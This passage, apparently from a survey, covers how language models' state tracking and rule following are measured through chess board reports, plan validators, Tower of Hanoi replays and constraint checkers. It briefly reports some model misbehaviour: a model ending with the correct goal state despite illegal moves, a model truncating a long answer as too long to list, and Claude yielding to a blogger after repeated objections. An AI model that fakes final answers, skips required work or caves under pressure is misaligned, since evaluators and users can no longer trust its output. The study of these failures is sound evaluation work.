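For example, suppose the only move so far in the two-column game was L, so the true state is (1,0), but a model reports (0,1). One-step precision is 1 because both columns have room on both boards. Two-step precision is 3/4 because a random player starting from the reported board plays LL a quarter of the time, and LL is illegal on the true board. Three-step precision is 0 because every legal three-move sequence from the reported board has two Ls, and the true left column has room for only one more disk.

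In general, precision shrinks exponentially with m. If a share p of the moves stays legal on the other board at every step, then p_m = p^m. If the share varies but never exceeds some M below 1, p_m is at most M^m. Simple sampling therefore takes about 1/p_m sequences, on average, to find one that is legal on both boards. With p = 0.5, that means about 1,000 sequences for ten moves and a million for twenty.

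Harang and colleagues therefore estimate each step separately. Among sequences that have been legal on both boards so far, they estimate the share vᵢ of next moves that keep them legal on both, and multiply:

$$p_m = v_1 \cdot v_2 \cdots v_m.$$

In the example, the three factors are 1, 3/4 and 0. Each factor is usually much larger than the product, so it takes fewer samples to estimate. If the share is the same throughout the tree of possible games, the number of samples needed grows with the square of m instead of exponentially. On uneven trees, the result is right only if the surviving sequences get the right weights. In a trial on two very different boards, the stepwise estimate was far more stable than the simple one.

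They then tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 10,000 human games from Lichess. They cut the games to set lengths between 5 and 50 moves, with 2,000 games per length, and asked the model for the FEN string. Its average four-step precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. The rank correlation between precision and edit distance (Kendall's tau, which compares how two scores order pairs of answers) was 0.69 overall but weakened as games got longer. Part of the overall figure probably reflects game length, since both scores get worse in longer games. The correlation among games of the same length is a better guide to whether edit distance can replace precision, which takes more computation, and it is too low for long games.

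The paper also reports that the probability of a legal next move stayed near one, but gives no figure. This is unlikely to refer to the reported boards, because a precision of 0.015 over four moves implies that only about 35% of single moves are legal on both boards, if the share is constant from move to move. It may refer to moves that GPT-4o proposed, in which case the model could continue a game much better than it could write down the position.

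### Newer models and exact positions

Models improved quickly after GPT-4o. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) gave models a starting position and 1 to 15 half-moves, and required the exact resulting FEN string, including the counters. The 300 state-tracking problems belong to a set of 1,100 on the basic rules, and GPT-5 with reasoning solved 97% of the set. It therefore solved at least about 89% of the state-tracking problems, even if all of its roughly 33 errors were among them. The test is easier than that of Harang and colleagues, whose games were up to 50 moves long.

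Chess is also a familiar game. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested models on 35 games, with the rules of each given in a formal language. This language represents a state as a set of facts, such as which piece is on which square. The paper scored answers by exact match and by overlap, which is the number of facts shared by the answer and the true state, divided by the number of facts that appear in either. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models tested.

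| Task | Overlap, chess | Exact, chess | Exact, all 35 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after one move | 0.998 | 85% | 95.6% |
| List of all legal moves | 0.783 | 15% | 83.9% |
| State after five moves | 0.993 | 65% | 73.4% |

After five moves of chess, the overlap was nearly perfect, even though a third of the positions contained an error. A high overlap is easy to get because most facts about a chessboard stay the same from one move to the next. The model found it harder to list the legal moves than to give the next state. Requiring an exact list is a strict test in chess, since leaving out one of 30 or so moves makes the list wrong, but the overlap for legal moves was also much lower.

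Some inexact answers were harmless. In two versions of checkers, the initial state includes facts about the white squares, which the pieces never use, and the formal rules drop those facts after the first move. Models often kept them, which made their answers fail exact match but did not change which moves were legal. A wrong move number in the FEN string has the same effect.

In one game, battlebrushes, the best model got only 30% of five-move states right, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got all of them. The larger model's average overlap with the correct states was also 0.300, so every answer that wasn't perfect scored zero. A readable but wrong state would normally share some facts with the right one, but an answer that the parser can't read automatically scores zero. Świechowski and colleagues report that the model repeatedly made syntax errors in this game while getting the facts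 right.

### Four causes of an illegal move

A legality rate alone is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't show why a move failed. The model may not know the rule, or it may have lost track of the position. It may know the rule and the position but still fail to work out which moves are legal. It may also choose a legal move but write it in a form that the checker can't read. Researchers can partly separate these causes by giving the model the rules, the board or a list of the legal moves, and seeing which errors disappear.

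In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 chess positions. They showed each model either the board or only the moves played so far, in both cases with and without a list of the legal moves. The table gives the share of answers that were legal.

| Model | Board and list | Board only | Move history and list | Move history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 86.9% |
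| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 98.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 94.7% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 98.2% | 77.3% |

The first three models reason at length before they answer. o3 failed 0.4% of the time with both the board and the list, 2.0% without the list, and 13.1% without either. Most of its illegal moves without either therefore came from losing track of the position. DeepSeek-R1 had the same problem, but worse. Liu and colleagues read its answers and found that it was trying to rebuild the board, which became very difficult in long games.

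GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, made many illegal moves without the list, even when they could see the board. Hiding the board did not make them do worse, and Claude improved, perhaps because a sequence of moves looks more like the game records in its training text. These results make it doubtful that GPT-4o, an older model of the same general type as GPT-4.1, nearly always continued games legally.

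Liu and colleagues ran a second test that helps locate GPT-4.1's difficulty. They showed models a board, named a square, and asked which piece was on it and where it could move. GPT-4.1 identified the piece 98.0% of the time. It found 92.1% of the legal moves, and 89.3% of the moves it listed were legal. So it could usually read the board but made more mistakes working out the moves. o3 scored 98.5% on all three measures.

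Models can still misread a board supplied in the prompt. Wen and colleagues added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to prompts that already contained the FEN string. The list added no information, but it raised overall accuracy from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some errors that look like poor chess reasoning therefore come from misreading the notation.

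Failures on a single rule are easier to see in simpler games. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested models on Ludo, in which players roll dice to race their pieces around a track and need an exact roll to finish. The prompt described the rules and the current position. Qwen-Plus made illegal moves only 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the roll would carry a piece past the finish. An average over ordinary positions would hide this gap almost completely. The model might have trouble with the rule itself or with the counting needed to apply it, but it can't have lost track of the position.

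Wen and colleagues used exact match throughout, but formatting problems can substantially lower scores on such tests. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts an answer as illegal if the move breaks the rules or if the parser can't find a valid move in it. The parser found no valid move in 0.07% of answers from GPT-5 with moderate reasoning and 14.4% of answers from Claude Opus, so Claude Opus's legality rate could not have exceeded 85.6% even if it had never broken a rule. The parser also rejects ambiguous moves, such as a knight move that two knights could make.

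*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) let models ask for the board and the legal moves at every turn of a game against an opponent that moved at random. Models without special training in reasoning still lost an average of 71.9% of their games because they failed to produce a valid action within the permitted number of attempts. The figure was 24.4% for reasoning models and zero for o3 at medium effort. Since the models could copy a move from the list, these losses are weak evidence of whether they knew the rules of chess.

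### Legality figures for models of 2026

*ChessBench* (2026) gives some legality figures for chess models released in 2026, but it is weak evidence. It is a six-page summary of results from a benchmark of the same name by Benjamin Brumfield, a machine learning engineer. Because it is on a York University website, it is easy to mistake for a York study. The blogger jonathan (2026) says in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* that the language model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the text. Claude at first disputed the blogger's argument and gave way after repeated objections, so its agreement adds no independent support.

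The benchmark's coherence score is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.810, Claude Fable 5 0.764 and the older o3 0.716. Neither factor can exceed 1, so at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games contained an illegal move. If errors were independent and the model made 40 moves per game, its score would correspond to about one illegal move in 460. The document doesn't include the number of games played or whether the models were shown the board.

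Its main evidence that models lose track of the board is that a list of legal moves raised the legality rate of "Claude Opus", version unstated, from 8% to 73%. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the list removes the need to know and apply the rules as well as the need to track the board, and any of these could have been the problem. A model that still fails 27% of the time when given the legal moves must also have some other difficulty, most likely with the instructions or the format. In the tests of Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a legal move 99.6% of the time when it had the board and the list.

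### Predicting a text world field by field

The same kind of test works outside board games. A text-based simulator takes a description of a world and an action and has to predict the next state, such as whether the door is open, how full the kettle is, or who holds the key. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of such transitions from text games and concluded that GPT-4 was an unreliable simulator.

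Scores on this task depend heavily on how much of the game state stays the same after each action. An ordinary chess move changes two squares, so a program that just copies the old board gets 62 of 64 squares right, or 96.9%. Copying the old state also does well in a text game where most actions don't change most objects. A score is therefore informative only when compared with this baseline or, for a single field, with the score from always giving the most common answer.

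*RLVR-World* (2025) divides the test cases of Wang and colleagues into those where the action changes the state and those where it doesn't. All the models it tested did much better on the second kind. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 34.7 percentage points on unchanged states but by only 8.9 on changed ones. The model then rivaled GPT-4 in overall accuracy but still trailed it on changed states, which require a transition rule.

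Babayev, Sinitsa and colleagues (2026), in *SerenAI*, report a similar spread in a company's internal test. Their model predicted the exact resulting state in 42.0% of cases and correctly predicted whether the process had ended in 81.5%. If about 80% of the processes in the test had not ended, a program that always answered "not ended" would do almost as well on the second measure. They mention this kind of imbalance but give no baseline figures, so the 81.5% is hard to interpret.

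Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, avoid the problem by scoring only the fields that change. A prediction counts as correct if it names the right field and its right new value. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted changes that are correct) and recall R (the share of real changes that the model predicted):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A program that always predicts no change finds none of the real changes and scores 0 whenever something happens.

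The test covered eight models from 2026, including Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and six simulated worlds. When the prompt spelled out the rules and the models had to predict several stages without feedback, F1 ranged from 0.24 to 0.72. When the prompt described the rules only in general terms, the range fell to 0.03 to 0.15. The models predicted which rules would take effect, with scores from 0.28 to 0.50, better than they predicted the resulting values.

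Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the text of the rules and have not mastered how the worlds work. But a general description leaves out details that determine the exact values, so part of the drop comes from missing information that the models could not have inferred. The results with full rules are better evidence of how well the models apply rules. With full rules, the average F1 fell from 0.68 in the first stage to 0.44 in the last. With the vaguer rules it fell from 0.27 to 0.04, but when the models received the true changes after each action, it stayed almost level, at 0.43 in the first stage and 0.39 in the last. Much of the long-range failure therefore comes from errors that build up when nobody corrects the state.

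The final state can be correct even if a rule was broken along the way. In an example from the same paper, a guard needs a card from a courier to open a gate, but the gate could end up open without the courier handing over the card. In a separate set of tasks, models had to run such a world as a story unfolded. They completed 69% to 81% of the required items but satisfied only 51% to 74% of the requirements about cause, order and timing. Another language model judged whether the events had happened, so these figures are less certain than the F1 scores.

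### The board a model reports and the board it uses

A correct report shows that a model can work out the position when asked, but the model may not do so before every move. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the history of the game, it mostly responded to the last move and seemed to guess. Asking the same model for the full board might make it work out a position that it otherwise wouldn't. The difference can be large for models that reason in writing, because they can replay the game move by move before they answer.

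A wrong report is even weaker evidence. Harang and colleagues note that the model may have tracked the game and then misreported its state. It may also have tracked only the part of the board it needed to make legal moves.

Comparing a model's move with the board it reports is more informative than either alone. If an illegal move would have been legal on the reported board, the model has probably tracked the game incorrectly. If the move is illegal on that board too, the model has either failed to apply the rules or not used the board it reported. Balogh and Jelasity made this comparison with boards they decoded from activations. Asking a model to report the board makes the comparison possible even when its activations are secret.

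The order in which a researcher asks for the board and the move matters. A board that the model writes before a move becomes part of the input for that move and may prevent the error that the researcher wanted to study. Asking for the board after the move can't affect the move, but the model may work out the position only then. To find out whether a model uses a board that it has written, a researcher could change one piece on that board and let the model continue. Moves that are legal only on the altered board would show that it does, much as edits to Othello-GPT's activations showed that it uses its internal representation of the board.

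## Replaying plans and puzzle solutions step by step

When a model writes out a whole plan, a program can check it without needing the model to report the state. The program starts from the known opening position, carries out the actions one at a time and finds the first one that the rules forbid. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal, had such programs long before language models could plan. The best known is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004.

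### How a validator checks a plan

VAL reads problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the preconditions and effects of each kind of action. Preconditions are facts that must hold before the action, and effects are facts the action makes true or false. A problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

*Plansformer* (Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a hand stacks blocks on a table. Block b4 starts on b2, which is on b3, and b1 stands alone. The goal is a single tower with b4 at the top, then b1, b2 and b3. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another or unstack it. It holds one block at a time and can only take or cover a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top of it.

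| Action | Preconditions that the validator checks | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| unstack b4 b2 | b4 is on b2 and clear, hand empty | b4 in hand, b2 on b3, b1 on table |
| put-down b4 | b4 in hand | b2 on b3, b1 and b4 on table |
| pick-up b1 | b1 on table and clear, hand empty | b1 in hand, b2 on b3, b4 on table |
| stack b1 b2 | b1 in hand, b2 clear | b1 on b2 on b3, b4 on table |
| pick-up b4 | b4 on table and clear, hand empty | b4 in hand, b1 on b2 on b3 |
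| stack b4 b1 | b4 in hand, b1 clear | b4 on b1 on b2 on b3 |

Every precondition holds and the last state matches the goal, so the plan is valid. If a model omits the action that puts b4 down, the validator stops at "pick-up b1" because the hand is still holding b4. But the plan's five actions all appear in the reference in the same order. If each action counts as one word, the plan gets a ROUGE-L recall of 5/6 and a BLEU score of 0.58. If the model instead stops after the fourth action of the full plan, every step is legal, and the validator reports only that b4 is not on b1.

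According to *SCOPE* (2026), when a plan fails, such a validator returns the number of the failing action, the facts that its preconditions lacked, and the goals that remain unmet. The first failure is the most informative, because later ones may only be consequences of it.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, point out that a validator only has to simulate a finite list of actions. When the conditions involve numbers, the validator also has to allow for rounding errors, which can require a tolerance.

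A validator doesn't need a reference plan either. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) accepts any plan that passes VAL. If the task is to find a lowest-cost plan, the model's plan must match the minimum cost computed by Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, but its actions can differ. Some tasks do use part of a reference plan. A model completing a partial plan must keep the given actions in their places, and one sorting a shuffled plan must use exactly the given actions.

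### Plans that resemble the reference

Pallagani and colleagues scored the same plans by text overlap and by validity. They fine-tuned CodeT5, a model trained on program code, to produce plans in four domains: Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi, Grippers (robots carrying balls between rooms) and Driverlog (drivers delivering packages by truck). Each domain had 18,000 problems with solutions from the planner Fast Downward, and they tested the model on a fifth of them. In the table, ROUGE-L, the measure of text overlap, combines precision and recall, and the last two columns are shares of all answers.

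| Model | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Valid | Valid and shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| GPT-2 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% |
| T5-base | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| CodeT5 before fine-tuning | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Plansformer, Blocksworld | 0.98 | 0.90 | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Plansformer, Tower of Hanoi | 0.97 | 0.95 | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Plansformer, Grippers | 0.94 | 0.92 | 83.0% | 69.5% |
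| Plansformer, Driverlog | 0.82 | 0.79 | 76.6% | 52.6% |

Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, had by far the highest overlap of the four models without planning training. But it produced fewer valid plans than T5-base and CodeT5, whose BLEU scores were close to zero. Pallagani and colleagues classed 99.85% of Codex's answers as sequences that the domain doesn't allow. Overlap can also misrank models that plan well. The Hanoi version of Plansformer had a higher BLEU score than the Blocksworld version, but its validity rate was five percentage points lower.

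On Driverlog, exact match would instead count valid plans as wrong. About 24% of the answers were valid but longer than necessary, so none of those could be identical to a shortest reference plan.

Plansformer had to learn each domain from examples, so its high validity rates don't show that it could apply rules stated in its input. The input gave the preconditions and effects of every action, yet a version trained on one domain produced no valid plans in the other three. Training on Blocksworld first did help with Hanoi. After further training on 14,400 Hanoi problems, the Blocksworld version produced valid plans for 97.1% of Hanoi problems, compared with 85.0% for the version trained only on Hanoi.

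### More legal steps without more finished plans

A valid plan has to be executable and reach the goal, and Huang and colleagues measured these two achievements separately. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, on 4,000 problems in plain English from each of eight domains. Then they tested several changes to the training:

- **Shuffling:** the problem descriptions list the same facts in varying orders.
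- **State notes:** the model writes out the preconditions and effects of each action.
- **Goal notes:** the model repeats the goal and estimates how many steps remain.
- **Corrections:** the training plans contain planted mistakes, each marked as wrong and then corrected.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model tries out plans and receives a reward for good ones.

The table gives the share of plans that were valid and, after the slash, the share that were executable. The notes and corrections were always combined with shuffling.

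| Training | Familiar lengths | Longer plans | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 99.3% / 99.8% | 34.8% / 42.3% | 0% / 20.1% |
| Shuffling | 99.5% / 99.8% | 35.0% / 48.3% | 0% / 75.5% |
| State notes | 98.9% / 99.5% | 29.5% / 43.0% | 0% / 100% |
| Goal notes | 96.8% / 98.5% | 12.1% / 18.7% | 5.5% / 53.4% |
| Corrections | 99.7% / 99.9% | 32.6% / 50.6% | 0% / 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.2% / 99.6% | 41.5% / 51.3% | 12.5% / 23.0% |

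Every model looks nearly perfect on plans of familiar length. Shuffling raised executability on longer plans by six points but validity by only 0.2. The gap between executability and validity was largest in the new domains, where the model that wrote state notes took only legal steps but never reached a goal.

Huang and colleagues see the gains in executability as real progress that a validity score would not show. That is plausible, since a model has to respect an action's preconditions to use it legally. But a plan can also stay legal by achieving little. The researchers counted a plan as executable only if it had more than three actions, which rules out empty plans but not plans that move a disk back and forth between two pegs.

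The gap between the executable and valid rates is the share of plans that ran to the end but missed the goal. For longer plans in Grippers, 76.0% were executable and 50.5% were valid, so about a quarter of all answers failed in this way. In Childsnack, where the planner makes sandwiches for children with and without allergies, the rates were 67.0% and 66.0%, so almost every failed plan contained an illegal step. Leaving a child out would usually produce a legal plan that misses the goal, so this result fits poorly with the researchers' account that the model often left out several children.

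Length was only part of the difficulty. In another test, the researchers supplied the first 15 correct actions of a longer plan, so the rest was a familiar length. The model with both kinds of notes then produced valid plans 54.2% of the time, up from 23.8% but still far below its 98.7% on ordinary problems of that length. To continue the plan, the model had to work out the current state from the actions already taken, as a chess model does from a list of moves.

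Recognizing a mistake was also easier than avoiding one. A model trained with corrections and both kinds of notes flagged wrong steps with 90.5% precision and 99.2% recall, but this did not improve its plans.

Reinforcement learning was the only method that raised validity on longer plans. Its reward combined a structural check with a similarity score. A valid plan scored 1, and any other plan scored the length of the longest unbroken run of actions it shared with the reference, divided by the reference's length. The Blocksworld plan without "put-down b4" would score 4/6. The model was trained on a tenth of the longer problems and tested on the rest, so longer plans were not entirely new to it. Ordinary training on the same extra problems helped less.

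### Collapse on the Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee and colleagues ran the best-known replay experiment. Their Tower of Hanoi simulator applies its four legality checks to each move, carries out the move if it passes, and compares the pegs with the goal at the end. If an answer fails, the simulator records the first illegal move and the type of error.

The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer. The version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and was close to zero for larger towers.

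Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. The shortest eight-disk solution has 255 moves, so if errors are independent, the chance of a flawless answer is

$$0.99^{255} \approx 7.7\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.999^{255} \approx 77.5\%.$$

A model whose error rate fell from one in 100 moves to one in 1,000 would go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Scoring by validity can therefore make gradual improvement look sudden, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued about exact match.

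The position of the first illegal move gives a graded score based on the rules, and it suggests that accumulating errors only partly explain why models fail on larger puzzles. With eight disks, the first error typically came at about move 40 or 50 (Shojaee and colleagues give both figures). If the error rate were constant, it would be about one in 45 moves, and a model would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it, so its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks.

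Claude's results with larger towers support this conclusion. It sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the entire 10-disk solution, so the model made errors in a sequence it could produce when the puzzle was smaller.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling of tokens caused the errors. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always chose its most probable token, and it did slightly better with sampling, solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. Sampling is therefore not the main cause. Longer answers still leave more room for error, because a model can be wrong at some steps even without randomness.

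Solution length is also a poor guide to which puzzle is harder. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that difficulty depends on how fast solutions grow, how many actions are available, and whether each move has only local effects. Checkers Jumping with eight checkers on each side takes 80 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve it 45% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Length alone therefore predicts that Checkers Jumping is easier, but the models tested by Shojaee and colleagues solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that took around 100 moves and consistently failed at Checkers Jumping and River Crossing puzzles that took a few dozen moves or fewer.

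### Output limits and an impossible puzzle

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the test's design caused the collapse. One objection was that models deliberately cut long answers short. Lawsen cited an answer that broke off with the remark that the pattern continues and that listing it all would take too long.

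Lawsen first calculated that 64,000 tokens are enough for only six or seven disks. That calculation assumed that a model repeats the whole list of moves at every step, an assumption Lawsen later dropped. If a model writes each move once, at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens.

Replay can help settle this dispute because it distinguishes an answer that stops early, whose moves are legal but don't reach the goal, from one with a real error, which contains an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first illegal move came 15% to 20% of the way through the eight-disk solution, far from any output limit. This is a good answer for eight disks, and they removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the experiment. *BeyondBench* avoids the problem by excluding puzzles whose shortest solution might not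 fit within a model's output limit.

Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, was correct. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which are impossible to solve. A simulator rejects every answer to such a puzzle, so a model that correctly called it impossible would still have scored zero. The revised paper uses only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say that their conclusion stands, because the models already failed with three pairs, where the solution has 11 crossings.

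A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), which tested it only on solvable River Crossing puzzles. It had little trouble when the boat held two, including with three pairs, and it reliably brought 100 pairs across when the boat held four. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat that held three.

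The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can solve the puzzle by repeating one safe pattern. With a boat for four, two pairs cross and one pair rows back, so each round trip leaves one more pair on the far side. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has few valid solutions, and none of them is so simple, but the validator gives solutions to both puzzles the same score.

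### One move at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the Tower of Hanoi when asked for a few moves at a time. They gave the model the current position, asked for a fixed number of moves, and began the next request from the resulting position. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. The limit on output length can't explain these failures, because each answer was short.

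In another test, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. This did worse, with failures starting at four disks. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing, so the share of legal moves would have been nearly perfect.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 solve the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models therefore could not lose track of the disks or break a rule. Their success rate still collapsed, and at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. Both models fell into loops. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position continued the same way as before about 40% of the time.

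The researchers also used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random player. This measure is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. As the number of disks grew, the models' choices moved away from both players' choices. The models were therefore following patterns rather than just guessing, but those patterns did not lead to the goal.

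Su and colleagues suggest that writing the solution in one pass lets a model draw on solutions memorized in training, and that a step-by-step setup makes this harder. The taxi model that failed after a single detour would be a similar case, because a memorized route is no use once the taxi has left it. But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because each result comes from a single run and neither model used extended reasoning in the step-by-step version.

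Because these reruns supply the position and block illegal moves, they rule out state tracking and legality as causes of failure, leaving only the choice of moves. A failure to finish is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't learned which moves are legal.

### Right answers with wrong steps

The prompt usually states the goal of a puzzle, so a model can end its answer with the goal state without reaching it through legal moves. Qwen3-4B did this in the seven-disk answer from *BeyondBench*, which contained illegal moves but ended with the correct final arrangement. A scorer that checked only the last line would have marked the answer fully correct.

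Final-answer scoring in mathematics has the same weakness. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the step is invalid because the same method wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4. Correct steps from correct premises can't produce a wrong answer, so the share of correct final answers is an upper limit on the share of complete, sound solutions. The difference is the share of answers that were right despite a faulty step. If a problem asks for a proof, there may be no final answer to compare.

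A model can also give a correct final answer by recalling it. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with their ordinary versions on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found that they performed similarly when given the same number of tokens. On AIME, a competition for American high-school students, the reasoning models did better, and their lead was larger on the 2025 problems than on those from 2024. The models scored lower on the 2025 problems than on the earlier ones, although people scored higher. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the older problems in training. Checking each step would not rule out recall either, because a model can recall a sound solution as well as a correct number.

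Checking the steps is harder in mathematics than in planning, because an ordinary written solution has no list of permitted actions. Proof assistants such as Lean check every inference in a formal proof, much as VAL checks every action in a plan. For solutions in ordinary language, researchers need human graders or another language model. Utsho and colleagues warn that a model's verdicts are only as reliable as the model itself.

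Puzzle simulators avoid this difficulty and can even check the candidate solutions a model considers while reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found differences that the final answers alone would not reveal. The model often solved easy puzzles early and then explored wrong solutions. On harder puzzles, it usually found the correct solution late, after several wrong ones. With eight or more disks, almost none of the candidates were correct.

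### Validated planning in 2026

Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles of increasing size and accepted only fully valid solutions. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and improvement on one type of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

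The collapse threshold is the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest. Even a solver with a constant error rate per move has such a point. On the Tower of Hanoi, a solver that gets 99% of moves right has its steepest drop between six and seven disks. At 99.9%, the steepest drop is between nine and ten. The threshold is therefore useful for describing how far a model gets, but it isn't evidence that the model starts solving the puzzle differently there. It also understates improvement, because cutting the error rate to a tenth adds only about three disks.

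Stronger models have come out since, so these thresholds probably understate what the best models could do by the end of 2026. The results also describe models working alone. Meyerson and colleagues had already solved a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without an error, using a system that voted on every move.

### Where a valid plan comes from

A replay shows that a plan works under the rules in the validator's files, so the result is reliable only if those files are correct. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) runs VAL on files known to be correct. In *SCOPE*, the system revises its description of the world as it goes. A plan can fit the current description and still fail in practice, so *SCOPE* also executes its plans in a simulator.

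Replay can't show how a model arrived at a plan. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The shortest solution has 32,767 moves, but the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. A correct program of this kind works for any number of disks, so it expresses the whole procedure, which no list of moves can do. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data. The computer running the program, rather than the model, also tracks the disks and applies the rules, which is where the models had failed.

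The reverse experiment gives a model the procedure and tests whether it can carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues put the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They report the same for Checkers Jumping, but that result is weaker evidence. The algorithm they supplied tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model following it would still have to do a long search.

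Tool access can change scores considerably. In *BeyondBench*, which covers arithmetic and logic as well as puzzles, removing tools lowered overall accuracy by 16.81% for GPT-5 and by 43.95% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. A validity rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say whether the model could run code.

Recall is harder to rule out, because a memorized plan passes every check. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models they tested did better on the Tower of Hanoi than on River Crossing partly because larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. One way to test for recall is to change a task's vocabulary but keep its rules. When Huang and colleagues replaced the names in two planning domains with misleading words, the models they tested produced no executable plans.

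## Scoring answers against a set of constraints

Some answers, such as a completed Sudoku, a seating plan or a staff timetable, have no steps to replay. The task specifies the constraints the answer must meet, but not how to produce it. A checker tests whether the answer meets each constraint.

### Turning rules into tests

In a logic-grid or "zebra" puzzle, the solver works out from clues which attributes belong to which house. Bruun and Smart (2025), in *MultiZebraLogic*, give an example with two houses. One resident is a nurse and the other a police officer, one reads fantasy and the other romance, and one plays handball while the other goes bouldering. If each word stands for the number of the house it belongs to, the three useful clues become

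$$\text{police officer} < \text{nurse}, \qquad \text{handball} \neq 2, \qquad \text{romance} = 2.$$

The checker also has to test that every attribute appears exactly once, or it might accept an answer with two police officers. In the solution, the police officer lives in house 1, reads fantasy and plays handball. An answer that swaps only the hobbies gets four of the six cells right and meets two of the three clues. For other kinds of clue, "next to" becomes |X − Y| = 1, and "two houses between" becomes |X − Y| = 3.

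Checking a schedule mostly means comparing times. A meeting from s to e clashes with an appointment from b to f if s < f and b < e. These strict inequalities allow a meeting to end at noon when an appointment starts at noon, following the convention in *Roles with Rails* (2026). A checker that used ≤ would reject the same meeting. A checker must also test the meeting's length. In an example from *EvoMem* (2025), Ronald is available from 3:15 to 9:30 PM and the visitor wants at least 105 minutes together. The proposed meeting, from 3:15 to 4:00, fits Ronald's hours but lasts only 45 minutes.

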